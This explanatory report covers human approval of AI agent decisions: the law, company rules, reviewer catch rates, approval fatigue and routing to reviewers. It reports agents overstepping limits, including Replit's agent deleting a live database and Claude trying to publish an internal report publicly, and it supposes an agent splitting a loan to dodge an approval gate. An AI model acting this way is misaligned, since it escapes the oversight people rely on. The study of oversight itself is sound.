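The GDPR and its British counterpart protect individuals, so they give the restaurant no right to a human decision if it is a company. If the owner is a sole trader, the sales records are personal data and the rules apply. They might also apply if the borrower is a company but the lender automatically checks the credit history of an owner who guarantees the loan.

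If the owner is a sole trader in Germany and the agent refuses the loan by itself, the lender would have to show either that automation was necessary for the contract or that the owner had explicitly consented. Necessity is difficult to show when a credit officer could have decided. The lender could avoid having to show either by having an officer decide, but only if the officer does more than confirm the refusal.

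In the UK the agent could refuse the sole trader without a person's approval. The lender would then have to explain the refusal, and the ICO's draft suggests that the explanation cover the data used, the period it covered and the risk factors the system identified. If the owner asks for a review, the officer who does it should have access to all the original data and must also consider new evidence, such as the plumber's bill. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives the lender up to a month to respond, or three months in complex cases, and these limits are too long to help a restaurant that must pay its cooks on Friday.

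An officer who approves or refuses within seconds, based on a short summary, would probably fail the ICO's test, which requires attention to the relevant data. A junior officer who can't change the outcome would also fail, however carefully they read.

Dorsey and Botha imagine the lender offering the loan before the owner asks, so a restaurant that the agent passes over gets no refusal, and its owner doesn't know there is anything to contest. Unrequested offers aren't obviously exempt, however, because the ICO's examples of decisions without meaningful human involvement include a bank's software choosing whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit.

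If the officer types the owner's illness into the shared model and the agent uses it to refuse the loan, the decision rests partly on health data. Both the EU and the UK restrict automated refusal much more tightly in that case, so giving the agent the missing fact can mean that the law requires a person to decide. An officer who makes the decision also needs a specific legal ground for using health data.

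In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles credit applicants, including businesses, to reasons for a refusal, but it doesn't require a person to make the decision.

### Medical necessity and the use of force

California reserves a narrower set of decisions for people but is stricter about who may make them. Its SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

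These requirements address the known problem of token approval. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims for doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account. A licensed doctor signed every rejection, so a rule requiring only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them.

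SB 1120 mainly protects patients from being wrongly denied care. Its approach makes sense where a refusal does the most harm to the person affected. A lender could copy it by letting the agent approve small loans and sending every proposed refusal to an officer. That arrangement would suit the restaurant less well if the greater danger was a loan it couldn't repay.

US military policy is looser about when a person must decide. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators need training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in urgent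 cases.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons explains that human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could therefore send out a weapon that selects its own targets within limits the commander has set. The directive has no test for whether an approval is only a token one, and it leaves officials much room to interpret "appropriate". The Pentagon can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is department policy. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was firmer, and committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

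### Rules that companies set for themselves

AI developers also reserve some decisions about their own models. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The company has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case gives reviewers specific claims to test, rather than only a request to approve the model.

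Requiring approval at each stage makes sense because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. The weakness is that the company proposing the release also runs the review, and competitors' releases may put pressure on both the proposal and the review. The company can also rewrite its own rule, and nobody outside the company has a right to appeal under it.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models concerns the proposer's behaviour instead. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

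An approval gate depends on this kind of restraint. If the lender requires an officer to approve loans above $10,000, an agent trying to get the restaurant its $20,000 could avoid review by proposing two $10,000 loans. Under Microsoft's ranking, it should leave the task unfinished and wait for the officer. However, Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training when it published the document in September 2026, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model may also fail to follow the code, so the lender should still add up loans to the same borrower.

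### Who takes the blame for a bad approval

When a rule requires a person to approve a decision, that person can be blamed if it goes wrong. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person blamed often had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

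One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel's designers had not given them a light that showed the valve's actual position.

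A credit officer could end up in the same position. Suppose the lender gives each officer 200 loan requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. The agent's summary leaves out a restaurant's unpaid taxes, the officer approves the loan, and the restaurant fails. The log contains the officer's signed approval but may not record who set the quota or decided what the summary should include.

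Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, takes the argument from individual accidents to the law itself. He examined 41 policies and found that they take three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, requiring that people can override the algorithm, or requiring that their involvement be meaningful. All three assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this. (The next section covers how often reviewers catch errors.)

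If Green is right, a legal requirement for human oversight can do more harm than having no requirement. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who checks it, and the public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, responsibility shifts from the agency's leaders and the software's vendor to that official.

The person at the end of a decision pipeline does sometimes deserve blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors declined to charge the company. Investigators criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. The company's failings don't excuse the driver, but they make it hard to defend prosecuting only the driver.

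A human-review rule can help people even if reviewers miss many errors. Uber's suspended drivers lost income and had trouble getting anyone to listen. A reviewer who could restore accounts would have been useful to them even if they caught only some of the mistakes. This is a good argument for a right to be heard, but it doesn't show that human review makes an unreliable algorithm safe to use.

Green proposes putting the duty on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification and approve or reject it. This answers the main problem with token approvals, because the agency could no longer assume that adding a person is enough. The process would be slow, though, and it suits a welfare office better than a private lender, whose customers have no say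 in its choice of software. For a lender, a regulator or the board could do the reviewing.

Some laws already place responsibility above the individual employee. The Dutch authority fined Uber, not the employees who ran the suspension system. According to the World Economic Forum article, Singapore's proposed guidelines would make boards and senior managers answerable for AI used in lending. But the same article praises having regulators hold one named bank manager responsible for a lending model's mistakes. She is accountable in a meaningful sense only if she can halt the model and has the staff to investigate it. Otherwise she is a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she doesn't control.

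Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and that developers should share it by building in pauses and displays that help people follow what an agent is doing. Companies that use agents should rotate reviewers, keep up their skills and train them to recognise fatigue. An advantage of these duties is that an auditor can check them before anything goes wrong.

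Institutional responsibility has its own weakness, since a board never meets the restaurant's owner and may treat fines as a cost of doing business. The owner still needs an officer who can reverse the refusal. A fair division would make the lender answerable for the agent, the quota and the contents of the approval request, and the officer answerable for reading the request honestly and withholding approval when it isn't good enough. The lender would also have to protect officers who withhold approval, because marking them down for slowing the pipeline would take away the authority that justified asking for their approval.

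## How well people catch errors when they approve

A lender responsible for its approval gates needs to know how many bad loans its officers stop. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals they stop, and a false rejection is a sound proposal they stop. The catch rate and the number of false rejections each mean little without the other, since an officer who refuses every loan catches all the bad ones and rejects all the good ones.

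### Ability and willingness to approve

Two loan officers can have different catch rates because one is better at telling good loans from bad, or because one approves more readily. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures this skill and readiness to approve separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

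Suppose an officer forms an overall impression of how risky each loan looks. Bad loans look riskier on average, but some sound loans look risky and some bad ones look safe. The officer refuses every loan that looks riskier than a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart the good and bad loans look to the officer. The criterion, c, measures where the officer puts the threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for an approver are:

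*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]*

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A higher d′ means the officer is a better judge, and a higher c means the officer is more ready to approve.

| Officer | Bad loans stopped | Sound loans refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
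| Strict | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker judge | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

The strict and lenient officers are equally good at telling good loans from bad ones. If the lender told the lenient officer to be stricter, that officer would catch more bad loans but also reject more good ones. The weaker judge needs better evidence or more training. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance often measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI, so they can miss a design that changes how much evidence people require before they decide.

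The best threshold depends on how common bad loans are and what each mistake costs:

*threshold = (sound loans ÷ bad loans) × (cost of refusing a sound loan ÷ cost of approving a bad one)*

Suppose 5% of the agent's proposed loans would default, so that sound loans outnumber bad ones 19 to 1. In the earlier example, refusing a sound loan loses a $2,000 fee and approving a bad one loses $10,000, a ratio of 0.2. The officer should therefore refuse a loan only if the evidence is at least 19 × 0.2, or 3.8, times as likely to turn up with a bad loan as with a sound one. At that threshold, an officer with a d′ of 2 would catch 63% of the bad loans and refuse 5% of the sound ones.

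If the agent improved until only one loan in 1,000 was bad, the threshold would rise to about 200, and the same officer would do best by catching only 5% of the bad loans. A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to a reliable agent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents a model in which people also do better by accepting more of an AI's advice when it is more accurate than they are.

Reviewers should reject more commands when a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose one command in 1,000 would wipe a company's customer database, and letting it run does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe command. The threshold falls to about 1. A reviewer with the same ability should now catch 84% of the dangerous commands, which means also rejecting 16% of the safe ones.

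An approval rate doesn't show whether people are able or willing to catch errors. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission to act. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A user who rejects exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, but so does a user who rejects 30 at random and catches only about one of the bad ones.

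### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how often approvers catch bad proposals, researchers need to know which proposals are bad, and the simplest way is to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

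The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. But even 17% is very low for clearly dangerous commands. Even a lenient tester who read the commands should have stopped most of them, so the most likely explanation is that most testers didn't read them.

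The testers had less reason to read the commands than a developer would at work, because none of the code was theirs and a mistake in a test environment wouldn't have affected them. The commands were probably also close to the irreversible or destructive actions that Anthropic designed the check to block. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the check stopped safe commands, so the two catch rates don't show how well either distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

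Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

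This comparison covers real work, but it is harder to interpret. The flagging system may flag different kinds of session in the two modes, and some users may keep manual approval for their riskiest projects. The grading model could also have misjudged what a user wanted. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But the gap in the experiment is so large that people would remain far behind even if working on their own code tripled their catch rate. The company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their business runs on.

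### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with answering many similar approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity treat it as a core weakness of human approval. An attacker could also cause it, for example by sending an approver dozens of harmless requests before a harmful one.

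Many users respond to approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do, so closer attention to it wouldn't have helped much. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

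Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was too small to be reliable. A developer can therefore read every line of a program and still miss a command the agent ran while writing it, such as one that sent a password file elsewhere.

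Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led them both to hear of more problems and to approve more requests. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

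### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for open-source projects. They submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. In aggregate, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in reviewers' earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of reviews.

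The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned that the agents' code was usually good. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, habituation, because comments fell as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had come to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it just as closely. This argument is weak, because even a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better.

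The approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The changes didn't get smaller, so they probably weren't easier to review. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Approvals rose more closely with each reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date. That counts against the idea that they rose only because the agents improved during 2025, but reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so they could not settle the question. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of habituation, because its commands were dangerous regardless of how many requests had come before.

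A lender would face the same uncertainty if its officers approved more of the agent's loans each year. It could compare default rates among the approved loans, but in a good year for restaurants, few restaurant loans might default even if officers had approved them carelessly. Having an independent expert reassess a random sample of approvals would be more expensive, but the lender would get an answer sooner.

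### Confidence without detection

Some reviewers check an agent's work and still miss the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

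The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded.

One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required tests. In 23 of these, they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one. Five times, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

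Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as tentative.

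The tasks were small and artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate is little help in predicting how reviewers elsewhere would do. The finding about confidence is more useful because it means a lender can't identify its weak approvals by asking officers how sure they are. The time officers spend on each request might be a better sign, at least until they learn that the lender is measuring it and start leaving requests open while they do other work.

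### Automation bias, rare errors and lost skills

Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, but automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. An officer may see that the agent recommends a loan and discount the unpaid tax bill in the same file. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related effect called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Asking the officer to record a view first would reduce the effect, but the officer would then have to assess the whole loan, and the agent would save much less time. People can also give an AI too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did.

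Rare errors are hard to find even without a machine's suggestion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which people searched simulated baggage for targets. Their miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. The threshold formula predicts part of it, since people who expect few targets should demand more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner. Better agents therefore make the remaining errors harder for an approver to catch, because those errors are rarer.

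Skill loss takes longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening at any moment, but must still step in when something unusual happens, which demands the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A credit officer who only approves finished assessments may gradually lose the ability to read a restaurant's accounts, and a new officer may never acquire it.

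Bainbridge's reasoning is persuasive, but the evidence for skill loss among approvers is thinner than the evidence for inattention. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, along with users' own reports that their thinking had suffered. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". None of these studies or reports measures whether approvers catch fewer errors after a year of approving.

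Clinical data also don't establish whether reviewers lose skill when they use AI. The radiologists who overruled an AI tool less often in its second year may have lost skill, but the drop in rejections alone isn't enough to tell. A direct test would compare how well the same people read scans without the tool before and after a long period of using it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided. This would keep a lender's loan officers in practice and show whether they were getting worse, but it would slow decisions on the loans they reviewed unaided.

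### Approving plans instead of steps

Asking people to approve a whole plan can reduce the number of requests. A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, because users can compare it with what they wanted. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its requests for individual permissions.

The difference suggests that people read plans, but the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch, since a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. To learn whether people catch more errors when they review plans, researchers would have to plant the same faults in plans and in single steps and compare the catch rates.

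People can also miss a dangerous step when they approve a plan, because the step may not be in it. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked the attempt. A person asked to approve a plan to share the report with colleagues would have had no reason to object.

A pipeline can cover part of this gap by stopping when the agent departs from the approved plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in before leaving the plan, compared with 34% of the other developers.

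At the lender, an officer might approve a plan once, such as offering up to $20,000 to every restaurant with two years of steady sales. The officer could think hard about that rule, but nobody would then review individual cases, such as a restaurant whose owner is ill.

### Planted test cases

Airports plant fake threats to keep their screeners alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software inserts stored images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners therefore see threats more often and learn whether they found them, and their employer can measure their performance.

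Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planting extra targets helps people find rare ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment they found 68.0% of the real targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, and false alarms didn't rise significantly. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more of each image.

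In another experiment, students searched for two letters, but the planted cases contained only one of them. The students got better at finding that letter but not the other. By analogy, planting loan applications with hidden tax debts might help officers notice tax debts, but it wouldn't prepare them for a supper club whose January sales look like a boom.

Planted cases can also make people more suspicious without improving their judgement. Chen and Howe had students read simulated breast scans and compared planted cases with a second reviewer. With planted cases, each scan needed only one initial reader, and the students used the time saved to read extra scans that always contained a tumour. In the more realistic of the two experiments, they probably found more real tumours, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Their ability to tell scans with tumours from scans without was about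 the same as with two reviewers, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

The pipeline must never carry out a planted proposal, even if an officer approves it. Planted cases also take up officers' time, and officers may learn to recognise them. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend the method for AI agents, caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may use the results for other purposes. But with planted cases, a lender can measure its officers' catch rate within weeks, while defaults take months to appear. This faster measurement may be a better reason to use planted cases than any improvement in officers' attention.

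### Session limits and rotation

EU rules normally allow airport screeners to look at images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security. This fits decades of research on tasks like radar monitoring, where people miss more signals the longer they watch.

Recent evidence for a 20-minute limit on continuous screening is weak. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, one group of screeners did a simulated task for 60 minutes without a break, and another took ten minutes off after every 20. Neither group's performance declined, though the breaks reduced distress. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* reports that in a later study of officers at work, screening for 30 to 40 minutes seemed feasible if they could stop early when their concentration faded.

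*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly improved as they worked through a batch. The paper suggests that this differs from radar monitoring partly because a radar signal soon disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen as long as the reader needs. An approval request usually stays available too, so an approver may not need a break every 20 minutes.

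Anthropic's testers may have done so much worse after 50 requests because each request interrupted their main job, coding, whereas a screener's main job is to look for threats. If so, limiting the number of interruptions would help more than limiting the hours. A lender would then do better to give approvals to officers with time set aside for them than to salespeople between calls. This would require more staff, and restaurants would wait longer outside the officers' set times.

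Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of one agent's work, but they didn't test it. Rotation addresses a slower change, a reviewer's growing familiarity with an agent. Reviewers may come to approve more because they have grown careless, in which case a newcomer might look more closely. But they may also have learned where the agent is reliable, and rotation would lose that knowledge. It would also replace the officer who knows the restaurant's owner with one who doesn't. A lender could limit the loss by keeping officers with the same customers while alternating between loans with and without the agent's help.

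### A second reviewer

If either of two officers can refuse a loan and their mistakes are unrelated, officers who each catch half of the bad loans will together catch 75%. They will also refuse more sound loans, nearly 10% if each wrongly refuses 5%. The lender also pays for twice as much reviewing.

In practice the gain may be much smaller, because two officers often miss the same bad loans. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which a second searcher tended to miss the same rare targets as the first. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes that work as a test of seven remedies, including paired searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Other experiments found a benefit from a second reader, and Becker and colleagues call the evidence less conclusive.

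Two people checking each command in Anthropic's experiment would still have missed most of the dangerous ones. If each caught 13.6%, as the testers did, they would together have caught about 25%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share caught only slightly, to 89.6%, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through.

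### Asking less often

These remedies try to improve the approver's performance, but a pipeline can also send the approver fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire with each request and finds that asking them about every action can be less safe than asking about some. The study involved no human reviewers, so the request rate that works best in the model may not be best for a real team.

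The lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose 200 proposed loans a day include ten bad ones, and an officer who reviews all 200 is so rushed that they catch only two of the ten. If an automated check instead sends the officer the 40 riskiest loans, including seven of the bad ones, the officer has five times as long for each and might catch four. No person reviews the other three bad loans, but the lender makes six bad loans a day instead of eight. The gain depends on how well the check selects the 40.

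## How a pipeline chooses which cases to send to a person

If a lender's officer has time to read only 40 of the day's 200 loans properly, the lender must decide which 40. Fixed rules are the simplest way to choose. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any case that matches neither to a person.

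### Deny, allow or ask

The lender might forbid the agent to lend to anyone on a sanctions list or to raise its own lending limit. It might allow the agent to read sales records, draft offers and move a repayment date by a week. Neither set of rules covers the restaurant's $20,000 loan, so it goes to the officer. The pipeline has to check the deny rules first, because otherwise a rule allowing all loans under $10,000 would let through a small loan to a sanctioned borrower.

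Sending the remaining cases to a person is a sensible default, since nobody can list every action an agent might attempt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for internet access by Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can reach the sites OpenAI expects it to need, can't reach the ones OpenAI has blocked, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Huang and Zhou decide which list an action belongs on by asking whether it can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Moving a repayment date is harmless and easy to reverse, so the agent can do it alone. A $20,000 payment is large and hard to recover, so it needs approval. A $50 refund is also hard to recover, but the lender can afford a few mistakes and might let the agent issue refunds up to a daily total.

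Reversibility is easy to misjudge. An officer can unfreeze a restaurant's card payouts with one click, but if the freeze lasted over payday, the cooks have missed their wages. An action is reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time and can undo its consequences as well as the database entry.

Allow rules also tend to grow. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was working. Users who tire of the requests click "always allow", and nothing later narrows the permission. Wang and colleagues blame overly broad settings for an accident in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database. The agent had permission to change the database although it was only doing development work. Anthropic reports that by June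 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rules, many of them broad enough to permit practically any command.

Even well-maintained rules are crude. A $10,000 limit treats a customer of ten years the same as a customer of one week, though the officer's time is probably better spent on the newer customer.

### What one review is worth

The lender can compare reviews by estimating how much money each one saves. Suppose impostors who have stolen a restaurant's login sometimes fool the agent. They repay nothing, so a loan to one loses the full $20,000. Refusing a genuine owner costs much less, because four in five come back with proof of identity and get the loan. The fifth borrows elsewhere and the lender loses a $2,000 fee, so each wrong refusal costs $400 on average.

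Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *q* the officer's catch rate, *L* the loss if a wrong proposal goes through, *c* the cost of a review, *f* the false rejection rate, and *B* the benefit the lender gives up by refusing a sound loan. Compared with refusing the loan, paying it out without a review is worth, on average:

*(1 − p)B − pL*

With a review, the lender keeps the benefit only when the officer doesn't refuse a sound loan, suffers the loss only when the officer misses a bad one, and always pays for the officer's time:

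*(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − q)L − c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the value of the review:

*V = pqL − c − (1 − p)fB*

The review earns the losses it prevents, and costs the officer's time and the sound loans refused by mistake. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, a review costs $25, and the officer wrongly refuses 5% of sound loans. The result then depends on the catch rate:

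*q = 0.6: V = $240 − $25 − $19.60 ≈ $195*

*q = 0.1: V = $40 − $25 − $19.60 ≈ −$5*

The gate is worth $195 a loan when the officer is attentive, but it loses money when the officer is inattentive. It breaks even at a catch rate of about 11%, only slightly below the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers achieved.

Setting *V* to zero and solving for *p* gives the lowest chance of error that justifies a review:

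*p\* = (c + fB) ÷ (qL + fB)*

For the attentive officer, *p\** is 0.37%, so any loan with more than about one chance in 270 of being wrong is worth reviewing. For the inattentive officer, it is 2.2%, or one in 45. Under the formula, a manager who learns that officers are missing frauds should send them fewer loans until they get better at catching frauds, though the manager may be tempted to send more.

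The formula also shows why reversibility matters so much in the fixed rules. If the lender could recover 90% of a fraudulent payment, *L* would fall to $2,000, and even a review by the attentive officer would lose about $21.

*L* counts only the lender's loss, so the formula leaves out the wages the cooks miss and the harm to the real owner when an impostor borrows in the restaurant's name. The lender could add an estimate for those, but it can't sensibly put a price on its duty to give the owner a hearing, and some decisions must go to a person whatever the result of the formula. The formula also uses averages, so a lender that would go bankrupt after one very large mistake should pay for more reviews than *V* alone would justify.

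Besides stopping errors, reviews show the lender what *p* is for a new kind of loan, as with the supper clubs. They may also deter fraud if impostors know that a person will look.

The catch rate *q* must also be measured on the agent's own mistakes. An officer may catch 60% of frauds in general but far fewer of those that fooled the agent, because the cleverest impostors can fool both.

### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

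To use the formula on individual loans, the pipeline needs a *p* for each one, which usually comes from a model's own confidence. The pipeline acts on proposals when the stated chance of error is below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective classification because the model decides only some of the cases. With a stricter threshold, the model decides fewer cases and, if its confidence is informative, has a lower error rate on them.

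*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta uses to score proposed code changes for risk. Changes above a risk threshold go to human reviewers, while those below it can go live after automated checks and a review by a language model. RADAR has approved and released hundreds of thousands of changes. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-approved changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

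Those comparisons favor RADAR because it keeps the easy changes and passes the hard ones to human reviewers. A more useful result is that Meta found no loss of safety when it moved the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, which suggests that reviewers had been spending time on changes that didn't need it. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning project, now also lets an AI reviewer approve changes by its own maintainers.

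Learning to defer is a family of methods that decide, case by case, whether a model or a person should act. Unlike a confidence threshold, these methods take into account the person who would receive the case. They are usually trained on records of how well the model and the person each did on similar cases.

Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong about a supper club, and officers catch only 10% of its mistakes about supper clubs. It has a 1% chance of being wrong about a neighbourhood café, where the officer knows the owners and catches 60% of its mistakes. With the other numbers unchanged, reviewing the supper club is worth $56 and reviewing the café is worth $75. A confidence threshold would send the supper club to an officer first, while a router that had learned where officers are useful would send the café first.

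Such a router needs many past decisions by the same officers, including their mistakes, and few lenders have kept those records. It can also go out of date when an officer leaves, improves or gets tired.

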